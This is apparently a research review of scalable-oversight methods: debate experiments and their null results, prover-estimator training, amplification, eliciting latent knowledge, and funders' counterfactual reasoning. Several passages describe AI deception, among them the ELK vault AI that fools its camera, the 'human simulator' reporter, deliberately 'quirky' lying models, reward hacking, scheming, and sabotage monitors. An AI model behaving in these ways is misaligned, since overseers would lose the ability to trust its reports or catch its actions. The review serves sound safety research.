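The early experiments on debate show how much a good null result can contribute. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for one of two answers to each question. Each argument came with up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose an answer. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments.

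Quotations helped workers, but adding arguments did not help them further. On about half the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

The gain from quotations shows that these judges had room to improve and could benefit from help. The published data cover about 1,470 questions with three judgments each, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. If the judgments were independent, they would be enough to detect a gain of about three points. About a tenth of the tasks were attention checks with an obvious answer, and the typical worker got 89% of them right, so most of the judges were paying attention. In a pilot, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference.

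The result left open the possibility that debate works but had failed here because the writers argued independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They chose the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only quotations and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals.

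The researchers also had two people rate the writing of each item in a sample. Average scores for arguments and rebuttals were between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10, and 85% to 90% of rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer. Lazy or irrelevant writing is therefore an unlikely explanation for the negative result. Bad labels are harder to rule out, because some questions were about matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood, which the raters thought might be debatable. This experiment also left out the story-only condition, so it had no built-in proof that its judges could benefit from help.

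In both experiments, the judges could look at the story. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid it, so judges saw only the passages debaters quoted, and found that debate beat consultancy. A likely reason, described by Zhang and colleagues, is that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

Besides changing the judge's access to the story, Michael and colleagues used skilled debaters, longer exchanges and assigned consultancy as the baseline, any of which could also have contributed to the better result. They found that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Without the human debates, that null result might have counted against debate. Because the human debates showed that the judges and questions could produce a gain, GPT-4's weakness as a debater is the more likely explanation.

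In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used stronger language models and again hid the story from the judges. This time debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. On a few tasks without hidden text, debate did no better than direct answers. But the judge in those tasks was the same model as the debaters, so we can't tell whether debate didn't help because no text was hidden or because the judge was as capable as the debaters.

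In 2024, Kenton and colleagues separated two disadvantages a judge can have, knowing less than the debaters and being a weaker model. They compared four judge models on nine tasks of 128 questions each. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. The other six had no hidden text, but most of the judges were weaker models than the debaters. One set of difficult science questions appeared both with a hidden article and with no article, so the judge's disadvantage changed while the questions stayed fairly similar.

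Debate beat unaided judging on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, but it never beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, it had a small advantage or none. This is good evidence that much of the earlier gain came from passing on hidden text. A developer whose judges can read the source should let them read it before running a debate.

The results without hidden text don't rule out a benefit from debate. If separate groups had answered the questions in each condition, a single task of 128 questions could have reliably detected only gains of about 15 points or more. Pooling the five text-only tasks without an article, which had 640 questions in total, would lower that threshold to about seven points. Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise, but it could still have missed small gains. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their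 judge models had more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates, so poor judging could also explain the results.

Later results support that caution. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped several judges who could see everything the critic saw, and the people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* improved when no text was hidden from them. A critic's greater ability can be a source of debate's gains, in addition to hidden information.

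### Research guidance that didn't help

*Confirmation bias* reports a null result from one of the best-designed experiments so far. In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an eight-point gain.

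People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. If the groups were equal in size, the published averages and standard deviations give a 90% interval for the effect of about −2.6 to +0.6 points. Even allowing for rounding, the data rule out a gain of much more than two points, so the negative result isn't due to a small sample. Experts had verified the answers, so bad labels are unlikely. There was also room to improve, because GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

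The negative result could be due to weak assistance or to judges who couldn't have used better assistance, and the design doesn't rule out either explanation. When experts looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A third group with suggestions written by experts would have shown whether people could use good guidance. Without that group, the result is evidence against this guidance from this model, but only weak evidence about guided research in general.

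The paper's title refers to confirmation bias, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause either. After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Confirmation bias could explain this, but a reasonable person who knows that the model is usually right could also become more confident after searching for 20 minutes and finding nothing against its answer. A group that did its research before seeing GPT-4's answer would have helped to separate these explanations.

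The same paper's preliminary experiment is a much weaker null result. The researchers asked 192 people four questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a one-turn debate were right 73% of the time. The researchers saw no benefit over the model alone and moved on to a different method. But the debate group scored four points higher than the chat-only group, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +10, or wider if each person's four answers were correlated. The experiment therefore couldn't rule out a ten-point gain from debate, which would have been well worth having.

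The researchers also re-examined a positive result from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 test, in which people using a chatbot did better on exam questions than either people or the chatbot alone. In the new analysis, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 participant messages compared with 5.6, and people did best when they didn't chat at all. The researchers suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy beats either partner alone without the person checking the model's answers, but it would stop working as supervision once the model knew more than the person about everything.

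This evidence is suggestive at most, since people talk longer about harder questions. The story questions showed no such pattern. A new experiment could easily test the suspicion by recording each person's first answer and confidence, then calculating what they would have scored if they had kept their confident answers and copied the model's for the rest. If the protocol doesn't beat this score, the experiment hasn't shown that it helps people evaluate the model.

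### What it takes to blame the format

*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which the debaters argue as they like, whereas many theoretical protocols require them to split their claims according to fixed rules. If free-form debate fails, the cause could be the missing rules, but it could equally be debaters who miss flaws or a judge who can't weigh their arguments. To attribute the failure to the missing rules, researchers also have to test the same debaters, judge and questions in a structured format. If only the structured debates help, the missing rules are the likely cause. If neither format helps, researchers can't call the result a limit of debate unless the experiment also included a condition known to work.

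### A prover that never learned to play

Prover-estimator debate has such a structure. In theory, it stops a dishonest prover from benefiting from obfuscated arguments if the arguments are stable and both sides play well enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it on questions about long stories, with a stronger model as the judge. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards.

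Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives and the way models learn are structurally mismatched, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

The paper's own measurements point to a simpler explanation, which is that training barely changed the prover. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, so it got about 20 updates in a run of 100. A prover that has changed so little can't show where the incentives lead. Contrary to the abstract, it also can't have "converged" on strategies that exploit the estimator.

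Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, and saw similarly erratic results. But the eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations and used the same training procedure. If that procedure doesn't work, testing a somewhat larger model won't show whether scale matters. They list the models' size and limited computing power among the likely reasons the models didn't learn.

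Several other explanations are still possible. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. The stronger model's rulings were noisy, so the labels may have been poor. When the frozen estimator failed to give a valid probability, the software sometimes recorded a perfect score. The paper describes two baselines, direct answering and ordinary debate, but gives no results for either, so there is no evidence that this training setup could have taught these models anything.

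An easy first test would be to use the same code to reward the prover for something simple, such as quoting the story accurately. If it couldn't learn that, the problem would be in the training. Guan and Hou sensibly propose that future work check that the rulings are consistent, make sure that the prover can produce coherent subclaims, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, and only then train the prover and estimator together. The first three steps would establish the minimum levels of ability that the experiment lacked.

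Evidence against the incentives would instead be a prover that changes and earns more reward while its claims become less truthful, much as happened in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs without a critic.

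## Ideas carried from amplification into eliciting latent knowledge

A protocol that nobody uses can still be valuable if it gives later researchers a concept or a well-defined problem. This benefit is easy to claim, because papers on the same subject tend to share vocabulary and cite each other. A reader can check such a claim by identifying the concept, finding where later authors say they got it, and asking what they couldn't have done without it.

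The best-documented case of ideas carrying over is from amplification to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check its answer. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2018 papers on debate and amplification, and was also responsible for most of the steps between amplification and ELK.

### What an ideal team could understand

Amplification is meant to approach the answers of an enormous team of copies of one person. Christiano described the ideal version, HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). A person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same kind of machine to consult. In effect, the person consults copies, who consult further copies, without end. Christiano considered HCH his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment",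 though a "pretty problematic" one.

Even a perfect imitation of HCH would oversee a model poorly if the model knew something that no such team could work out. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define an overseer without this gap. Roughly, a universal overseer knows everything that the computation it oversees knows, while using only slightly more computing power. "Knows" is meant broadly, so if a program outputs 1 for 89, and would have output 0 if 89 weren't prime, an observer can credit it with knowing that 89 is prime.

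The definition compares the two sets of beliefs through the eyes of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations and E₁ the overseer's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

Suppose the overseer estimates a 20% chance that a bridge will collapse and the model estimates 70%. If the observer hears both estimates and still believes 20%, the model's estimate adds nothing to the overseer's. If the observer moves towards 70%, the observer thinks the model may have information that the overseer has missed.

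Christiano called the definition of universality preliminary. One drawback is that it depends on the observer. For example, a chemist couldn't regard a debate as universal if its judge knew no chemistry and couldn't learn it from the debaters.

Christiano's hard cases influenced the later work more than the formula did. Suppose a model simulates every atom in a room. It may accurately predict what the people there will do, although its variables describe only atoms. To access the model's latent knowledge, the overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hoped this hypothesis wouldn't be much harder to find than the simulation. He worried most about computations that work well for reasons nobody can follow.

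### Learning a guide instead of the answers

Debate has trouble with knowledge supported only by a long record of success. On the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by considering energy or forces. One prefers energy only because it worked better on past problems. The debaters could split that record into parts, as they would to settle a count of primes, but doing this for every such claim would be impractical.

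Imitative generalization, which Christiano had earlier called learning the prior, is meant to go through the data once and produce a guide that people can use afterwards. Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) with an example about photos of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photos are on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but can't recognise the breeds.

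1. Search over possible guides, each a set of instructions for labelling photos.
2. Have people judge how plausible each guide is in itself, and how likely the known labels would be if it were right. Models learn to imitate these judgments, because there are far too many guides for people to rate.
3. Choose the guide z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a photo and yᵢ its label.
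4. Have people use this guide to label some of the new photos, and train a model to copy them.

One guide might describe a husky as "a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and another as "a picture with snow in it". Both fit the labelled photos equally well. If people find the first 1,000 times as plausible, it scores higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. An ordinary neural network might well learn to rely on the snow. With imitative generalization, human judgment determines how to extend the known cases to new ones, and the models only have to copy people on cases like those they trained on.

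If the guide were a text containing everything a large network knows, it would be much too long to read, so people would need amplification or debate to help them find and weigh the relevant parts. The guide could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but the notes would have to be correct. Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". It addressed a specific weakness of debate and needed debate or amplification to work at full scale.

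### The diamond example

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded. The paper describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI operates many devices, and people can see inside the vault through a camera. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast looks best.

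Some of those actions might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. The predictor must contain information about the picture in some form, or it couldn't forecast what the camera will show. To extract this knowledge, developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

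Two kinds of reporter, a direct translator and a human simulator, would do equally well in that training. The direct translator puts the predictor's latent knowledge about the diamond into words, while the human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
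| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Developers can train only on the first two rows, because people watching the video would get the third wrong. Mistakes in the training labels even favor a human simulator over an honest translator. If people mislabel ten cases in 1,000, a human simulator that copies them perfectly matches all 1,000 labels, while an honest translator matches only 990.

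Christiano reached this version in stages during 2021. In May, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* discussed models that learn to predict people's answers instead of answering honestly. In June, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* added the case where the model and people describe the world in different terms. A collaborator then spent a week working with him on that case and wrote *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which now carries a note that the ELK report made it obsolete.

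### When a better-informed judge isn't enough

In the ELK report, debate and amplification are ways to get better training labels. Christiano and his co-authors tested each idea on paper. One side proposed a training method, the other looked for a situation in which it would fail, and a single plausible failure was enough to reject the method.

| Who labels the training cases | What this rules out | What can still go wrong |
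|---|---|---|
| A person watching the video | Reporters that get easy cases wrong | The reporter copies the watcher |
| A person who planned the trick | Copying the watcher | The reporter checks for every trick that people could think of, but no others |
| A person helped by debate or amplification | Relying only on what people know now | The reporter relies on what people could learn within the budget |
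| A person using the guide from imitative generalization | Relying only on what people could learn by ordinary science | The guide describes the world without any concept of a diamond, so the person can't label the cases |

For the third row, Christiano and colleagues assumed that debate and amplification worked as intended. The remaining problem was that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge using much less compute than any process that explains it to people. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does.

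Eliciting Latent Knowledge seeks a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI. Suppose training the vault's AI costs $100 million, the budget for oversight is $10 million, and using debates to teach people all the knowledge the AI uses would cost $500 million. Within the budget, people would learn only part of it, and the AI might tamper with the camera in a way that depends on what they hadn't learned.

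*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects that someone with a valuable diamond could pay more for a vault. In its comic sketch, the owner of a stolen diamond had ignored his friends' advice to buy a debate-based vault at five times the price. It also suggests having debaters argue about which actions to take, instead of using debate only to train the reporter.

Christiano explained in a 2021 AXRP interview why he cares so much about whether careful methods can compete. A company that uses a model's outputs without understanding them might outperform a more careful competitor, while adding some risk of disaster every year. The people willing to accept that risk would then end up in control.

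The objection is fair for a developer who can afford the extra oversight, or whose model knows little that people couldn't learn with help. The ELK report gives such a developer no reason to give up amplification. But the post is wrong to treat the lack of other objections as encouraging news about debate, because Christiano and his co-authors had set the other problems aside for the sake of argument. A footnote cites earlier work on those problems, including obfuscated arguments.

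"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" advises anyone who has to deal with a powerful AI at short notice to use debate and amplification as far as possible to improve the labels, train many reporters in different ways, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter reports tampering. If five reporters each had a 30% chance of reporting tampering when it occurred, and their errors were independent, at least one would report it 83% of the time. If each also raised a false alarm on 2% of safe actions, the group would flag nearly 10% of them. In practice the reporters would probably share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

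### From honest answers to explanations

Christiano and colleagues also tried to make training favour the direct translator by penalising reporters that were complex, slow or inconsistent, but they found a possible failure for each penalty. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look the same on camera. But a reporter could also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans for which even a full solution to ELK might not reveal the danger unless someone asked the right question.

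Christiano and his co-authors were most excited by an approach in an appendix, which would tell the two kinds of reporter apart by the reason their answers are consistent. Both might say, for example, that a diamond in the room after ten minutes is probably still there after eleven. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor represents those two facts as connected, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find plausible. The researchers couldn't yet say exactly what a "reason" was.

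*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose each of two alarms fails on 1% of nights. The first estimate is that both fail on one night in 10,000. If someone then notices that they share a power supply that fails on one night in 200, the estimate rises to about one in 200. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can change when someone notices something new.

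The same year, Christiano proposed using such explanations in a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would find an explanation of why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of the diamond, then flag any action for which that explanation no longer accounts for the forecast. If the image came from a picture in front of the camera, the detector should raise an alarm even though nobody could describe the trick. It might also raise one when someone fitted a new lens, so developers would need a way to deal with harmless changes.

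The ELK report introduced the problem that heuristic arguments and anomaly detection are meant to solve, along with an early form of the idea behind them. Neither uses amplification's method, because nobody has to split a question or judge an answer.

### Tests on models trained to give false answers

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They built 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the correct answers.

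They measured performance by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. A form of mechanistic anomaly detection scored 0.95 at identifying the untruthful behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) later found that detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

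These results show that a model can give a wrong answer while the right one is readable inside it, but they don't establish that a probe is a direct translator. The researchers knew the correct answers, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed person would say could have done just as well. Telling the two kinds of probe apart would take questions that such a person would get wrong but whose answers the researchers could establish some other way.

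### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC's aims have since become more specific. ARC had presented heuristic explanations and the problem of telling mechanisms apart as parts of one programme to make alignment robust, as 4o4-ai's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* recounts. Since 2025, according to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, it has concentrated on estimating properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling can. If a model produces a catastrophic output once in a billion runs, a million random runs would miss it 99.9% of the time, but an explanation of how the model works might give a good estimate of the rate.

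Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain mechanistically how a network behaves in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train the network against a better objective. At present, someone who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem has to run it on such problems and count the correct answers.

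The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives an intuition in favour of the second. Gradient descent can learn a general rule about falling objects instead of memorising separate facts about apples and pears, without being told when to generalise. A search for explanations might learn to make similar trade-offs.

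Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the project fails, there is a significant chance that this will be clear within six to twelve months. Research that grew out of amplification has so far produced a clearly defined problem, ways to test partial solutions and an uncertain research project, but no general method for getting honest answers.

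The plan has no human judge and no tree of subquestions, so it keeps little of amplification's method, though its motivation is closely related. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%. This could happen if, for example, people advised by untrusted AIs can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when an assistant points it out. Debate and amplification would also fail in that situation.

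### A weaker link to Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI can look like another descendant of amplification because it also uses a model to supervise a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described a method with two stages. In the first, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. The second is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful.

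Bai and colleagues call scaling supervision a widely discussed idea and cite the 2018 papers on amplification and debate as specific proposals for it. They credit other work more directly, describing their method as an extension of RLHF and its first stage as very similar to earlier work on self-criticism, including that of Saunders and colleagues. That group was trying to help people evaluate difficult work, so research on oversight may have had some influence on the method through its work.

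Constitutional AI needs neither debate nor amplification. No opponent tries to expose the model's errors, and nobody divides a question into parts that people can check. The citations support a shared aim and perhaps an indirect influence, but they don't show that Constitutional AI is a product of either protocol.

### Would researchers have found the problem anyway?

Researchers could have stated ELK without amplification. The formal problem statement in the 2021 report requires only a trained model, a question and an answer that the model "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues also give significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for working on the mismatch between human and AI descriptions of the world long before they did. They think an earlier discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky contains essentially the same counterexample as their human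 simulator.

But Christiano did come to the problem through the earlier work. He had worried that training might produce a capable agent with goals of its own, and turned to imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows without training it. The mismatch then turned out to be the main difficulty. Work on amplification also set a demanding standard for solutions. A solution has to give people access to what gradient descent has found, using few extra resources, even if the best available assistants can't teach it to them. Without that standard, a researcher could have answered the diamond problem by proposing better-informed judges.

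On this evidence, amplification made the problem clearer and probably brought Christiano to it sooner, but the problem didn't depend on it. A solution might depend on it more. In the plan Christiano and his co-authors sketch, people would use what a powerful model knows to score possible futures, then train a safer model on those scores. They would use ELK to learn facts such as whether the people in a predicted future are alive. They would still need amplification to work through those facts and decide which future to prefer.

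## Deciding whether the remaining benefit justifies the work

Nobody funding amplification in 2018 could have counted on getting a clear statement of ELK out of it. Useful by-products do turn up, but the people who work on these protocols could be doing something else, and a funder or research lead has to choose. These questions help:

1. What do we gain if the guarantee holds, even for models far more capable than their judges?
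2. What do we gain if the protocol works only up to some level of capability, and what would people use AI systems of that level for?
3. What do we gain if it helps only with current models?
4. Who would do the work without our money, how much later, and would they publish it?
5. What harm could follow, from faster progress in AI or from people trusting the method too much?
6. What else could the same people do?

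The earlier table of uses and assumptions helps with the first three. The others are harder, and researchers disagree sharply about them.

### An example with invented numbers

A project's counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with the funding and what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same: a theory project to find a debate protocol that tolerates systematic errors by the judge, or a tool project to train better critics for raters and AI judges. The values below are in arbitrary points.

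| Outcome | Value | Chance, theory project | Chance, tool project | Share companies would produce anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantee holds for much stronger models | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| The protocol works up to some level of capability | 100 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| It helps only current models | 10 | 14% | 60% | 90% |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 80% | 25% | – |

If we ignore the last column, the theory project is worth 10 + 5 + 1.4 = 16.4 points and the tool project is worth 15 + 6 = 21, so the tool project looks better. But once the funder subtracts what companies would have produced anyway, the three successful outcomes are worth 900, 50 and 1. The theory project is worth 9 + 2.5 + 0.14, or about 11.6 points, and the tool project 7.5 + 0.6 = 8.1. The ranking reverses because the tool project's value came entirely from outcomes that companies have their own reasons to pursue.

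The reversal is fragile. The tool project would lead again if the chance of a guarantee were below about 0.6% instead of 1%, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. It would also lead if companies would have produced less than about 15% of the middle outcome anyway. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which guesses matter than for choosing between the projects.

Harm can also change the result. Suppose that whenever a protocol works up to some level, there is a 10% chance that a company relies on it beyond that level, which subtracts 300 points. The theory project then falls to about 10.1 points and the tool project to 3.6. If the chance were 18%, the tool project would be worth nothing. This calculation leaves out the risk that people might apply the theory project's theorem where its assumptions don't hold.

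Even when companies would have built a critic without the funder's help, they would often have built it later. If they would have built the same critic two years later, the funder has bought two years of its use. Those two years could provide most of the critic's value if AI systems do a great deal of alignment research during them.

### Would companies do it anyway?

Rohin Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, regretted that a funder's request for safety proposals put so little emphasis on how to build AI that does what its developer intended. Fabien Roger, who had earlier argued for open consultancy, doubted that more ordinary work on methods such as debate would help. He thought companies would find and use the methods without any push from safety researchers if they made models more useful, and would otherwise ignore them because the evidence that they reduced risk would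 be weak. He held this view with low confidence and later added a note that it was at least somewhat wrong.

Roger also said he would change his mind if a method had better safety properties at no extra cost, but was so hard to get working that companies would adopt it only after somebody had shown them how. He said a realistic demonstration of the bad outcomes that follow when a developer leaves debate out would change his mind too.

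Shah thought debate mostly fitted the first description. He would bet weakly that companies' capability researchers won't work it out by themselves, because debate training involves many fiddly design decisions and each trial is expensive when several models are learning at once. He agreed that debate didn't work yet and thought the main obstacle might be that models weren't capable enough.

Google DeepMind's later results on mathematics support the point about fiddly decisions, since the critic ruined early runs and the researchers fixed this by limiting its word count. The results also show that a company's own researchers can do this work, so an outside funder should ask what such teams are leaving undone or unpublished.

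It may also be worth practising a method before anyone needs it. Shah argued this about MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's approval instead of later outcomes. He said that a company that first tries MONA after problems have appeared will probably do it badly, whereas researchers who had practised would know how to give the approval.

He also described a benefit that a company could easily overlook. Ordinary training might produce a coding agent that leaves out error checks to make programs run faster. When the programs failed, the company would conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. It would discover that the failures had a common cause only if it compared this agent with one trained differently. Roger found this at least plausible. But without decent evidence of such hidden problems, he would advise companies to spend their safety budget on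 other measures first, such as using weaker models where possible.

They eventually agreed that the request had left out some exciting research on debate. Roger's example was testing debate against subtle reward hacking that ordinary benchmarks don't detect. This seems a better use of outside money than raising benchmark scores, which companies already have a strong incentive to do.

### Useful models or honest ones

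The case for better rewards has at least two parts, which differ in counterfactual value. Zach Stein-Perlman posted an off-the-cuff explanation in which Shah described the aim of debate as a reward signal "that the AI cannot hack". Shah hoped this would make reward hacking less likely, and probably also scheming, in which a model hides its own goals and waits for a chance to pursue them.

Buck Shlegeris replied that people should distinguish between the reasons for wanting good rewards. He thought the most important reason was that a model trained on a flawed reward is less useful. This fits his view in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that oversight is a matter of degree. He agreed that bad rewards make misaligned goals more likely, but didn't expect the effect to be overwhelming. He also wasn't convinced that models exploiting a flawed reward would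 cause a catastrophe without warning, because developers should see earlier models exploit rewards with milder results.

Shah was less sure, and thought bad rewards might have a large effect on scheming. He didn't expect scheming to take developers by surprise either, though he agreed it was somewhat more likely to. He added that better training lets a smaller model do a given job, and he thought smaller models were less likely to scheme.

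If Shlegeris is right, companies will pay for the main benefit themselves, so a funder should discount it heavily. The exception is help with work that companies neglect, which may include parts of alignment research. If Shah is right, better rewards also produce a benefit that customers can't see. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on a flawed reward and on a repaired one, then comparing how the copies behave on unrelated tasks where they could deceive. If the copies behaved alike, the argument from honesty would be weaker, at least for models of that size.

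Shah and Shlegeris also disagreed about monitors, models that watch another model's actions for sabotage. Shah hoped that debate training would improve them. Shlegeris objected that sabotage is rare, so developers have to invent examples to train a monitor, and they already know the right labels for those. Shah answered that some invented "dangerous" actions would turn out to be harmless, and that debate could correct their labels, which would reduce false alarms. Developers could also prompt a general reasoner trained by debate to act as the monitor, and use the invented examples only to test it or improve its prompt, so that it would be less likely to learn the examples' quirks. Both ideas are reasonable, but a funder should value them as proposals.

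Shah suspected that the disagreement came from a difference in temperament. He is more willing to back a technique with a broad argument and only moderately interesting examples, because he expects people to find better uses for it later. ELK is some evidence that this happens. But any broad technique could have benefits that nobody has thought of yet, so a funder who counts them for debate has to count them for its rivals too.

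### Could partial success do harm?

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy led to a long argument in the comments about whether such research should be done. Joe Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, thought that before the research produced a method that worked, it was likely to produce one that many people believed in and that then failed catastrophically. He saw value in learning how and when debate fails and how to predict it, but probably none in showing that some version of debate gets higher scores on benchmarks.

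The danger Collman described is false assurance, or unjustified confidence in a method. People who feel safer may take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Collman was thinking more of companies deploying models sooner and governments regulating them less than of careless users. If officials see several companies' safety teams working on debate, they may conclude that experts expect it to be enough. But the researchers may be pursuing it only because they don't expect anyone to adopt stronger measures.

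Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that this argument would count against most safety work in most fields. That work, he said, reduced risk even though hardly anyone worried about risk compensation. He doubted, for example, that people had spent much time on it when deciding whether to put seat belts in cars.

Collman accepted the history but not the comparison between AI and cars. Companies can build AI without understanding it, a single failure may be impossible to recover from, and each generation can do things the last one couldn't. Research tends to fix problems people already understand, so their estimate of the risk may fall much further than the risk itself. With cars, people correct such mistakes after crashes.

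Shah didn't think the effect was large. He argued that if all work on building safe AI stopped tomorrow, companies would go on at nearly the same speed, so fear can't be slowing them much. Collman answered that he didn't expect to influence the most reckless companies. He was concerned with a world where governments had already restrained those companies and careful but slightly overconfident people made the decisions.

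Shah also separated risk compensation from opportunity cost, the possibility that weak measures reduce the will to adopt strong ones. He thought this effect depends on how much people will give up for safety, how much time is left, and whether the stronger measure is feasible. He was fairly optimistic about the first two and pessimistic about the third. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, and perhaps below 1%. Collman said Shah's list of factors left out how much each measure would improve safety.

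They disagreed mainly about whether technical work can reduce the risk much without extensive international coordination. Shah granted that if it can't, much of it, including debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate. Collman thought technical work would rarely be enough. He gave perhaps a 25% chance that any low-risk way of solving alignment with AI assistants exists without a huge slowdown, and was uneasy about putting even 10% on people finding and following one. But he would gladly accept a 5% chance of success if people noticed in the other 95% of cases that the plan wasn't working and changed course.

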